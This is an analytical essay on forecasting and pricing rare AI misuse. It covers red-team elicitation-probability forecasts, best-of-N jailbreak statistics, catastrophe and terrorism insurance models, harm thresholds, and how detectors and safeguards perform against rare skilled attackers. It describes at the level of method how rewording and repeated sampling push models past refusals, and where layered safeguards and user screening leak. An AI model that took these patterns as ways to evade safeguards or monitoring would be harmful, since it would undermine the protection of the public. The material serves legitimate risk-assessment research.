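A red team can learn more from a failed query if it measures how close the query came to working. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 99 times may answer it on the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one given query draws a specified harmful output its elicitation probability. They use the elicitation probabilities of a small set of test queries to forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries that users will send. The method has four steps:

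1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by drawing many outputs or by calculating the model's probability of one particular harmful output.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = c − kψ, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, the share that corresponds to the worst of n queries. This gives a score of (c + ln n)/k, which converts back into a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

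The double logarithm in the second step spreads out very small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance has a score of −2.6, a one-in-a-hundred chance −1.5, and a 50% chance 0.4. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the line can never forecast a chance above 100%. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. If the scores belong to the Gumbel type, ln S falls almost linearly at the top of the range.

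Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) at the threshold for the top 1% of queries and 10^(−4) at the threshold for the top 0.1%. A tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. Because the fitted line is straight, each further tenfold increase divides the exponent by 1.5 again.

| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast worst-query risk |
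|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

In the test, the query most likely to work had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Among a million queries, the company should expect at least one to have about a 1 in 15 chance.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the actual worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

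Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a lognormal curve fitted to all the test queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The lognormal probably does worse because ordinary queries determine most of its shape, while their method uses only the ten riskiest.

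Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the lognormal. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 3,000).

Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes every other way to give the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs per query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average forecasting error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

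A model can also be unsafe when no single query is very likely to succeed. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one success the aggregate risk. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts of it were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the lognormal forecasts.

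These results apply under favourable conditions. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and no attacker changed a query after seeing the model refuse. The later sets were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets, whereas companies may receive billions of queries a day. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which queries were in the test.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of query

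The forecast did worse on queries that real people had written. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used prompts from chatbot users that were marked as toxic in the dataset, and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models they tested.

The forecast can be wrong for three reasons. Random noise in the ten highest scores tends to make it slightly too high. The true tail may also curve away from the straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The test set may also lack a rare and dangerous kind of query that appears after release, which always makes the forecast too low.

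Suppose one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about 100. If the test contains none, a line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary prompts. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, a better curve wouldn't help if ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Queries from an unusually skilled attacker could easily be rare in this way.

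They changed the model instead of the forecast, fine-tuning it so that the straight line would predict the worst cases more accurately. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and about 3 on the toxic prompts. But they tested the models only on the kinds of input used in training, and such training can't prepare a model for a method that only the attacker knows.

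### Cheaper estimates of rare failures

Jones and colleagues often relied on one fixed sentence because it is expensive to draw enough outputs to see a rare failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, cut the cost with importance sampling. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, draw outputs from it, and give each harmful output a weight:

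weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

To estimate how often the original model would fail, the researchers add up the weights of the harmful outputs and divide by the number of outputs drawn. Suppose 250 of 500 outputs are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, so each has a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 outputs drawn from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no failures.

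Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They also found that a single answer can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely response. When they drew 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocent rewording also changed the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to a different model, the worst of 25 rewordings raised it from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

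They then used 30% of these reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. This was an easy test, because a random split puts some wordings of nearly every request on both sides. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use this version on a closed model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator and suggests using its results as inputs to the forecast by Jones and colleagues.

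Attackers can also try the same request again and again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt. They model how these chances vary between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. If a is the parameter that sets how many requests have chances close to zero, the share that resists N attempts can be predicted from the share that resists a smaller number n:

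share resisting N attempts ≈ share resisting n attempts × (n/N)^a

For example, if 100 attempts all fail on 40% of requests and a is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts will all fail on about 16%. A simpler estimate, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, would predict that no number of attempts will succeed on any of that 40%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each of 159 requests to predict the share that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. In one comparison, an attack method that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken its rival by the 15th, so a test with one attempt per request can rank attackers wrongly. Each prediction applies only to the attacker, model, grader and requests tested, and all three attackers were automated.

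Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, add the share of users who are hostile, which they call η. The chance of a violation in one turn of a conversation is then

η × chance of a violation with a hostile user

If one user in 1,000 is hostile and hostile users succeed 5–25% of the time, the chance that a randomly chosen user is hostile and succeeds is between 0.005% and 0.025%. SCARCE estimates such small chances by dividing the path to a failure into stages. With five stages that each have a one-in-ten chance, the overall chance is one in 100,000. Wang and colleagues calculate that about 100,000 samples can estimate this chance as accurately as ten million ordinary samples.

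Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction. When they moved to a different style of attack without recalibrating, the error was about 42%. Their mathematical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value, but it doesn't limit how far the estimate could fall below the true value.

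η also doesn't describe how skill varies among hostile users. The result is the same whether 1,000 hostile users each succeed in 10% of attempts or 100 of them always succeed and 900 never do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they only scale the risk up or down and don't model how users behave. A version with separate shares for novices and experts would be more realistic, but it would require knowing how many experts there are and how often they succeed.

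### Data on individual testers

None of these methods can estimate the risk from rare skilled attackers by calculation alone. They extrapolate from a sample of queries to more queries of the same kind, and a skilled attacker may send a different kind.

Sampling real traffic would help somewhat. Suppose 5,000 attackers send 200 queries each. A random sample of 1,000 of these queries would come from about 900 different people and include about ten queries from the top 1% of attackers, which is much better coverage than 20 testers provide. But the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any query from the most capable attacker. The company would also first have to recognise disguised hostile queries.

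Results for each tester would be more useful. Totals such as 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts don't show whether a few people or hundreds of people were responsible. For every participant, including those who never succeeded, researchers would need to know

- what experience the person had beforehand
- how many hours they worked and how many attempts they made
- when they first succeeded, or when they gave up
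- how many of the tasks their method worked on, and how harmful the outputs were

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-team participants reported how long they had spent developing each attempt. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats the number of strategies tried before the first success like survival time in a medical trial, so that runs without a success still count. The same analysis could use each tester's hours of work instead, with separate curves for novices and experts.

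A company could combine those curves with an estimate of who its attackers are. Suppose that, after 100 hours of work, 0.1% of novices and 40% of experts succeed. If the attackers were 4,950 novices and 50 experts, about five novices and 20 experts would succeed, so experts would account for 80% of the successes. The overall success rate would be only 0.5%, and if 20 testers were drawn at random from this population, there would be a 90% chance that all 20 would fail.

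Researchers could also test forecasts about people the way Jones and colleagues tested forecasts about queries. They could pick 20 of the 464 competition participants at random, forecast the best result among the other 444, repeat this thousands of times and count how often the forecast was too low. The British and American government institutes that test AI models already have the full data. If the forecasts were accurate, researchers would be justified in extrapolating from 20 people to a few hundred who entered the same three-week competition, but an attacker may have months to prepare and may never enter a competition.

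## How catastrophe models treat deliberate attacks and AI misuse

A red team can't show how much harm the most capable attacker would do, and records of past attacks may not include anyone like that. Insurers have a similar problem when they price cover for disasters that have rarely or never happened. They use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of events to make up for the short historical record.

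### From simulated events to a price

Modellers first used the method for natural disasters such as storms and earthquakes. It has five steps:

1. Write a catalogue of possible events, such as hurricanes of different strengths and paths, and estimate how often each would happen.
2. Estimate the damage. For a hurricane, this means working out the wind speed at each place and the share of a building's value that such a wind destroys.
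3. List the exposure, which is the insured property and people at each place.
4. Calculate the loss from each event and apply the terms of the policies, such as the most that the insurer will pay.
5. Combine the losses with the frequencies.

The last step gives two results. Expected annual harm is the sum of frequency × loss over all the events. The exceedance curve gives the chance that losses exceed each possible amount. If events happen independently and at steady rates, the chance of at least one event larger than x in a year is

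1 − e^(−F)

where F is the combined yearly frequency of all events larger than x.

Here is an invented catalogue with only three kinds of event.

| Event | Number per year | Loss from each | Expected annual harm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 100 | $1 million | $100 million | 18% |
| Large attack | 0.1 | $500 million | $50 million | 9% |
| Disaster | 0.002 | $200 billion | $400 million | 73% |

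The expected loss is $550 million a year, and 73% of it comes from an event expected once in 500 years. In nine years out of ten, neither of the larger events happens and the loss is about $100 million. The chance of a single event costing more than $1 billion is 0.2% a year. The chance that a whole year's losses exceed $1 billion is about 0.7%, because two large attacks in the same year would also pass that amount.

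The disaster's frequency is the hardest number to estimate. The next table shows how the results change if it is ten times higher or lower.

| Disaster expected once in | Expected annual harm | Disaster's share | Chance in a year of an event costing at least $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $4.15 billion | 96% | 11.3% |
| 500 years | $550 million | 73% | 9.7% |
| 5,000 years | $190 million | 21% | 9.5% |

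Expected annual harm varies 22-fold, while the last column hardly changes. The argument about the disaster therefore matters to anyone who needs the expected annual harm, but not to an insurer who only wants to know how bad the worst year in ten will be.

### Terrorism models after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) reports that nobody had modelled how much insured value was concentrated in Manhattan. In its list of the ten costliest attacks for insurers up to the mid-2000s, 9/11 caused 82% of the losses from property damage and business interruption, and the next costliest attack, an IRA bomb in London, caused about a twentieth as much as 9/11.

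Companies that modelled natural disasters adapted their methods to terrorism. They could use engineering to estimate the damage from a bomb, but there had been too few large attacks to estimate how often each kind would happen. Major argued in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* that terrorism differs from other catastrophes because it involves human intelligence and intent, and proposed borrowing game theory from wartime research.

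The mathematician Gordon Woo modelled terrorism risk for Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which launched its terrorism model in 2002. His *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* starts from the principle that terrorists follow the path of least resistance, an idea that RMS (2020) credits to the terrorism expert Magnus Ranstorp.

In Woo's method, experts rank cities and types of target by how attractive they are to terrorists. Woo assumes that attractiveness falls by a constant factor with each step down the ranking, and that defenders protect the most attractive targets best. The chance P that terrorists choose a target of type T in a city of tier C is then

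ln P = a − b₁C − b₂T

If each step down the city ranking halves the chance of being targeted, a skyscraper in a fourth-tier city is one eighth as likely to be attacked as one in a first-tier city. Allowing for defences shifts some of the probability away from the most attractive targets. This adjustment partly answers Brown and Cox's objection that attackers respond to what defenders do, but the formula covers only where an attack happens, not how often attacks occur.

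Woo also gives a simple illustration of timing. After a successful large attack, the government tightens security, and no other large attack succeeds until security relaxes. If U is the yearly rate of successful attacks while security is relaxed, and V is the yearly rate at which tight security relaxes, the long-run frequency of successful attacks is

UV / (U + V)

The average gap between attacks is therefore 1/U + 1/V. If tight security lasts five years and terrorists then need two years to succeed, the gap averages seven years. Keeping security tight for ten years lengthens the gap to twelve years.

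RMS got the rates from experts, including senior US officials from a forum sponsored by the CIA (Insurance Journal, 2002). *Managing the Risk of Terrorism?* (Woo, 2004) describes how RMS also let clients switch between several "Risk Outlooks", or sets of assumptions about the future threat. This is a sensible way to handle a guessed number, because clients can see how much their results depend on it.

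Mitchell and Silke compare the three models that insurers commonly use.

| | RMS | Touchstone | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 7,000, mostly in major cities | About 300,000, all in the US | About 1.3 million worldwide |
| Smallest bomb | 272 kg | 226 kg | Under 25 kg |
| Largest biological attack | 75 kg of agent | 1 kg of agent | Agent not specified |
| Source of frequencies | Past attacks, difficulty, foiled plots and the groups now active | Past attacks and a panel of security officials | Past attacks weighted by age, then adjusted by up to 20% |

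RMS and Touchstone cover only rare, severe attacks. They leave out small bombs because these are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. Sunstone also covers frequent, smaller attacks, including small bombs, shootings and truck attacks.

Sunstone's weights are a poor fit for rare disasters. An attack counts 0.65 for its first five years, and its weight then falls in steps to 0.02 after 25 years. On this scale 9/11 would have counted 0.65 in 2005 and would count 0.02 now, although nobody has learned since then that such attacks are 30 times less likely. The rule makes sense for common attacks, whose pattern changes, but it gives a rare disaster almost no weight after 25 years just because it is rare.

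### Why governments share the largest losses

After 9/11, insurers abruptly stopped covering terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that construction projects froze and airlines stopped flying until the government stepped in. In November 2002 the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover. In return, the government agreed to pay part of the losses from a very large attack. *Modelling the unthinkable* (Lyon) describes how this left insurers looking for a way to price the risk.

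Insurers needed the help partly because their estimates were uncertain. Woo (2005) told Congress in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* that the less confidence insurers have in an estimate, the less willing they are to risk their capital on it. In the three-row example, an insurer who expected a disaster once in 500 years would need at least $550 million a year in premiums, while one who expected it once in 50 years would need over $4 billion. Few customers would pay the higher price, and an insurer who charged the lower one could go bankrupt.

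A government also has more influence over the risk than an insurer. An RMS paper reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2013) argued that terrorism insurance is really insurance against the failure of counterterrorism, and counterterrorism is the government's job.

Britain already had a similar arrangement. An IRA bomb in the City of London caused about £800 million of damage in 1992, and within months major European reinsurers, which insure other insurers, announced that they would exclude terrorism from their coverage. The government then agreed to meet 90% of the claims that premiums couldn't cover, according to Mitchell and Silke.

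These arrangements keep cover available, but because taxpayers carry much of the risk from the worst attacks, the price of terrorism insurance is a poor guide to how likely those attacks are.

### When one failure hits many clients

Terrorism modellers worry about insured buildings that stand close together. In cyber insurance, the corresponding danger is that many clients depend on the same supplier, and being far apart does not protect them.

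Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million in an outage. If the outages are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 0.2%. Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use one cloud provider, which has a 1% chance of failing each year. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion when the provider fails.

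Cyber modellers therefore map which clients depend on which suppliers, simulate a supplier's failure, and add up the losses of everyone who relies on it. Insurers have modelled failures of the large cloud companies this way for years, according to Trout and colleagues, who want similar modelling for AI agents because three developers supply the AI models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A flaw in one of those AI models could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Many application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, which should limit the damage.

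A moderately skilled attacker who happens to disrupt a shared supplier could do more damage than an expert who breaks into a single company. Shared suppliers can therefore concentrate harm in a few events without concentrating it among the most capable actors.

### Checks against real losses

There is little evidence that terrorism models predict losses well. Mitchell and Silke found hardly any academic research on the question and relied on the modellers' own documents. They did not compare the models' results with real losses, which they left to later work. They suspect that insurers find the models good enough because there have been few large losses since 9/11 and insurers don't know the risk well. Mitchell works for the reinsurance broker that owns the Sunstone model, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's faults.

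Others doubted the models from the start. Lyon reports that when one company put Washington in its highest risk tier, the city's insurance regulator complained that such models were inherently unreliable because they had too little data on human behaviour. In *Is game theory a useful tool for terrorism insurance?*, Gori and Padrone (2007) wrote that financial markets and international institutions also thought the models did not make attacks more predictable.

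Engineers can check a model's damage estimates against individual bombings, but its estimate of how often disasters happen is much harder to check. The United States has gone about 25 years without another attack as costly as 9/11. The chance of such a quiet period is 61% if these attacks happen on average once every 50 years, 95% if once every 500 years, and 99.5% if once every 5,000 years. The quiet period is therefore only slight evidence for the lower frequencies. Cyber models have the same difficulty, as the earlier forecast of hacked records by Wheatley and colleagues shows.

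### SaferAI's nine models

AI misuse has even less history, so modellers rely more on judgement. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model uses the four factors introduced earlier.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, from past incidents and expert reviews. They then asked how the factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a set of hacking tests. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the models, which covered ransomware against small companies. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed the answers with the others and estimated again. The full exercise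 required about 50 such estimates from each person, so for the other eight models the team used a language model to simulate five different experts.

A simulation then combined the experts' answers. In each of many runs, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values together. The result is a range of estimates for the expected annual harm, which reflects the experts' uncertainty.

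With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, but neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The models therefore don't support the claim that AI mainly helps novices or that it mainly helps experts.

This is weak evidence, because in eight scenarios it reflects only a language model's opinions. In the one scenario that human experts also rated, they expected a much larger rise in harm than the model did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their main estimates are also based on outdated AI. Their separate estimates for AI that can solve every task in the tests were considerably higher, and by mid-2026 models solved about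 93% of one of the two test sets.

### How the tail drops out

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles extreme events poorly. They think damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, but they asked experts for an average and a range around it, so each expert had to account mentally for rare catastrophes.

Experts can find it hard to estimate the average cost of an attack when a few attacks cause most of the harm. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is $1.1 million, but an expert who pictures a normal attack will say $100,000. Murray and colleagues cite research finding that people asked for a central estimate tend to give the most likely value instead of the average.

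The curves they fitted to the answers also have a fixed upper limit. For quantities such as damage, they used the PERT distribution, whose average depends on the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the lowest loss is set at zero, the most likely at $1 million and the highest at $100 million, the average is about $17 million. Lowering the highest loss to $20 million cuts the average to $4 million, even though the most likely loss is unchanged. The simulation can never draw a loss above the highest one, and when that is $100 million, only about one draw in 80,000 exceeds $90 million. A power law with a tail exponent near 1, as some studies find for cyber losses, would put far more of the expected harm at the top of the range.

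In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce expected harm, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the simulated experts' responses suggested that the AI of 2025 might hinder a skilled team. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so part of the apparent benefit seems to have come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

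Averaging across experts creates a different problem. Suppose eight experts expect the $200 billion disaster once in 5,000 years and a ninth expects it once in 50 years. The average frequency is about once in 417 years, and 93% of it comes from the ninth expert. The median is once in 5,000 years, and the ninth expert's estimate has no effect on it. The disaster adds $480 million to expected annual harm if modellers use the average and $40 million if they use the median, and the calculation doesn't show which is better.

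Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the tail separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a stated amount, which an exceedance curve gives.

### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurers have less reason than researchers to estimate every AI risk, because they can refuse to cover a risk. Many haven't decided whether to cover AI. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from policies that didn't mention AI, so insurers were carrying the risk without charging for it.

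AI exclusions are spreading. In January 2026 the organisation that writes much of the standard wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover harm that a company does to others. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that one of them removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this exclusion was on thousands of policies by September. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers who mention AI exclude it more often than they cover it.

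These exclusions mostly matter to companies that use AI themselves. The victim of a hacker who used AI would normally claim on a cyber policy, and Jones Day (2026) lists cyber policies among those that may still cover losses involving AI. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that there is no clear standard. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence for pricing separate AI cover, said in an interview that few companies have bought it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

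Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover per company by 2030 if they shared data and tested AI systems regularly. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this market.) But they say insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal use of AI. They expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that, governments would have to carry most of the risk, as they do for terrorism, perhaps helped by a fund that AI developers pay into or by bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. So even a thriving AI insurance market would probably not price the worst kinds of misuse reliably.

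### Expected harm as a threshold

Regulators can't exclude a risk, and some researchers want them to use expected harm to decide which AI models need stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues tried this in July 2026. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released that April, would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks.

About 73% of the estimated added harm comes from the two lowest of five levels of attacker, through phishing, business email fraud and common malware. Anterola and colleagues describe the dominance of low-level attackers as a modelling choice, so it is not evidence that ordinary offenders cause most of the harm. They started from a worldwide total of $500 billion a year and divided it among ten types of attack. The wide range around that total would put the added harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

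Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly total for damage with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on frontier AI that applies to the damage from a single incident. A yearly total of $67.9 billion could consist of 67,900 frauds of $1 million each, all far below the legal threshold. They acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough guide.

Even the lowest estimate of added harm from public access is far above $1 billion, so the uncertainty doesn't affect that conclusion. It does affect the conclusion for access limited to vetted customers, where added harm is below $1 billion with the central estimate of cybercrime but may not be with the highest. Added harm also depends on how well the vetting works, which the researchers had to guess.

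A rare disaster makes the threshold much harder to use. In the three-row example, ordinary and large attacks add up to $150 million a year. Expected harm exceeds $1 billion a year if the $200 billion disaster happens more often than once in about 235 years. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the limit is once in about 1,200 years. A regulator who applies the threshold is therefore judging how often the disaster happens, even if that judgement appears only as part of a total. A company that estimates its own risk could stay under the threshold by estimating one disaster in 250 years instead of one in 200, and nobody could show from any record that the estimate was wrong.

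This matters most for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues describe how the chance of success depends on each stage of such an attack, but they found too little evidence to estimate the expected harm. The threshold therefore works best for common cybercrime, where a rare disaster matters least.

Another proposed trigger, for cyberattacks, doesn't depend on money. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network with a fixed amount of computing. Mythos Preview did this in six of ten attempts, and no model released before 2026 had done it. Outsiders can repeat such a test, but it doesn't measure how much harm would follow.

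Regulators could also set separate limits on the expected harm from common attacks, where estimates can be checked against yearly figures, and on the chance of an event above a stated size, such as 1,000 deaths. The second limit would still require guessing how often such events happen, but not how far the deaths might exceed 1,000. That guess would be explicit, and a low estimate for fraud couldn't offset a high one for a pandemic.

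## Which safeguards suit a concentrated risk

A safeguard that stops 95% of attackers can leave most of the harm in place. Suppose the harm each attacker would do follows a Pareto distribution, and the safeguard stops everyone except the most harmful 5%. By the formula given earlier, those 5% account for 0.05^(1 − 1/α) of the harm, and the safeguard removes only the rest. A safeguard that stopped 95% of attackers at random would remove 95% of the harm on average.

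| Tail exponent α | Harm removed by stopping the least harmful 95% | Harm removed by stopping a random 95% | Harm removed by stopping only the most harmful 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 95% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 63% | 95% | 37% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 95% | 76% |

When harm is very concentrated, it matters more who the safeguard stops than how many. With α = 1.1, stopping only the top 5% removes three times as much harm as stopping everybody else. (The 95% for random stopping is an average. With α = 1.1, the result for any one group of attackers depends heavily on whether the worst few get through.)

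Real safeguards probably stop the least skilled attackers most often, because skill helps people both get past a safeguard and do damage afterwards. Developers respond by using several safeguards at once, which they call defence in depth. Suppose a model has three layers of protection, each stopping 90% of novices and 50% of experts. If the layers work independently, one novice in 1,000 gets through all three, compared with one expert in eight. Out of 990 novices and ten experts, about one of each would get through. If an expert does 100 times as much harm as a novice, the layers remove 94% of the harm, and experts cause nearly all of what remains.

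Nobody knows the true percentages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI, and notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Finding 100 people among 100 million

Stopping the most dangerous attackers is hard because they are rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 100 million users are planning a serious attack, and a detector flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 99 dangerous users but also raises about 100,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the targets were 100,000 fraudsters instead, the same detector would find 99,000 of them and still raise about 100,000 false alarms, so about half of its flags would be correct.

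Waiting for repeated flags before acting greatly reduces the number of harmless users caught. Suppose every user sends 200 requests, and each request has a 5% chance of being flagged if the user is dangerous and a 0.01% chance if the user is harmless. If the company acts only after three flags, it catches nearly all of the 100 dangerous users and only about 130 harmless ones. But if a plan needs just ten requests, the rule would catch only about one dangerous user in 100. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a virologist whose normal work looks suspicious will set off the detector repeatedly.

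A company can also review cases in stages, reserving human review for those that remain after automated checks. Suppose a more careful automated check narrows the roughly 100,000 flags to 98 dangerous users and 5,000 harmless ones. At 20 minutes each, human reviewers could check them all in about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If they recognise 90 of the dangerous users and clear all but 100 of the harmless ones, nearly half of the people still under suspicion are dangerous.

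These stages miss ten of the 100 dangerous users, and the remaining harm depends on which ten. If harm follows a power law with α = 1.1, the most harmful user accounts for about 63% of the expected harm from all 100.

Identity checks can confirm that a supposed virologist works at a university, but they don't reveal what anyone intends. They also make bans harder to escape. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that people who copy the abilities of the company's models often use thousands of fake accounts, so banning one account may achieve little without some check on who is opening the next.

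Screening is much easier when companies check users before giving them access to a dangerous capability. Suppose a company admits 10,000 vetted users and one of them is dangerous. That is 100 times the rate in the general population, and a detector that wrongly flags about one in 1,000 harmless users would raise only about ten false alarms. Vetting can still fail against insiders, since a biodefence researcher like Bruce Ivins would have excellent credentials.

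### The cost in privacy and access

A company has to keep records of what people ask in order to look for repeated signals. When Anthropic announced its strongest models in June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it said it would keep all traffic on them for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to detect attacks that stretch over many requests. After customers complained, it designed a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud space, where the customer does any human review by default. This is better for privacy, but it seems to give weaker protection if the attacker runs the company doing the review.

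Harmless users also lose access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it is less likely to miss a dangerous one. Anthropic calls this a safety margin.

Whether a margin is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose the 100,000 false alarms each cost someone $100 of lost work, or $10 million in total. If the 99 dangerous users would each have committed $10,000 of fraud, the detector prevents less than $1 million of harm. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, it prevents about $2 billion of expected harm. Someone who thinks the disaster risk is real can therefore accept far more false alarms than would be reasonable for preventing fraud.

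A lack of identity checks can also cut off legitimate users. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and the public version was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

Few developers expect their safeguards to be unbreakable, but a safeguard can still make misuse take so long that most attackers give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, shows how a developer could turn that delay into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and has four steps:

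1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. Each tester's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.
2. Experts estimate a time-cost curve, which gives the chance that an attack succeeds for each amount of time the attacker puts in. They draw one curve for attackers without AI and another for attackers with an unprotected model.
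3. The developer adds the delay measured in the first step to the curve for the unprotected model. If three months of work now takes a year, an attacker needs a year to reach the chance of success that used to take three months.
4. Experts estimate how long attackers would be willing to keep trying.

The expected annual harm is then

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how attackers' willingness to spend time is distributed. The developer calculates this for the protected model, subtracts the same figure for a world without the model, and compares the difference with a threshold set in advance.

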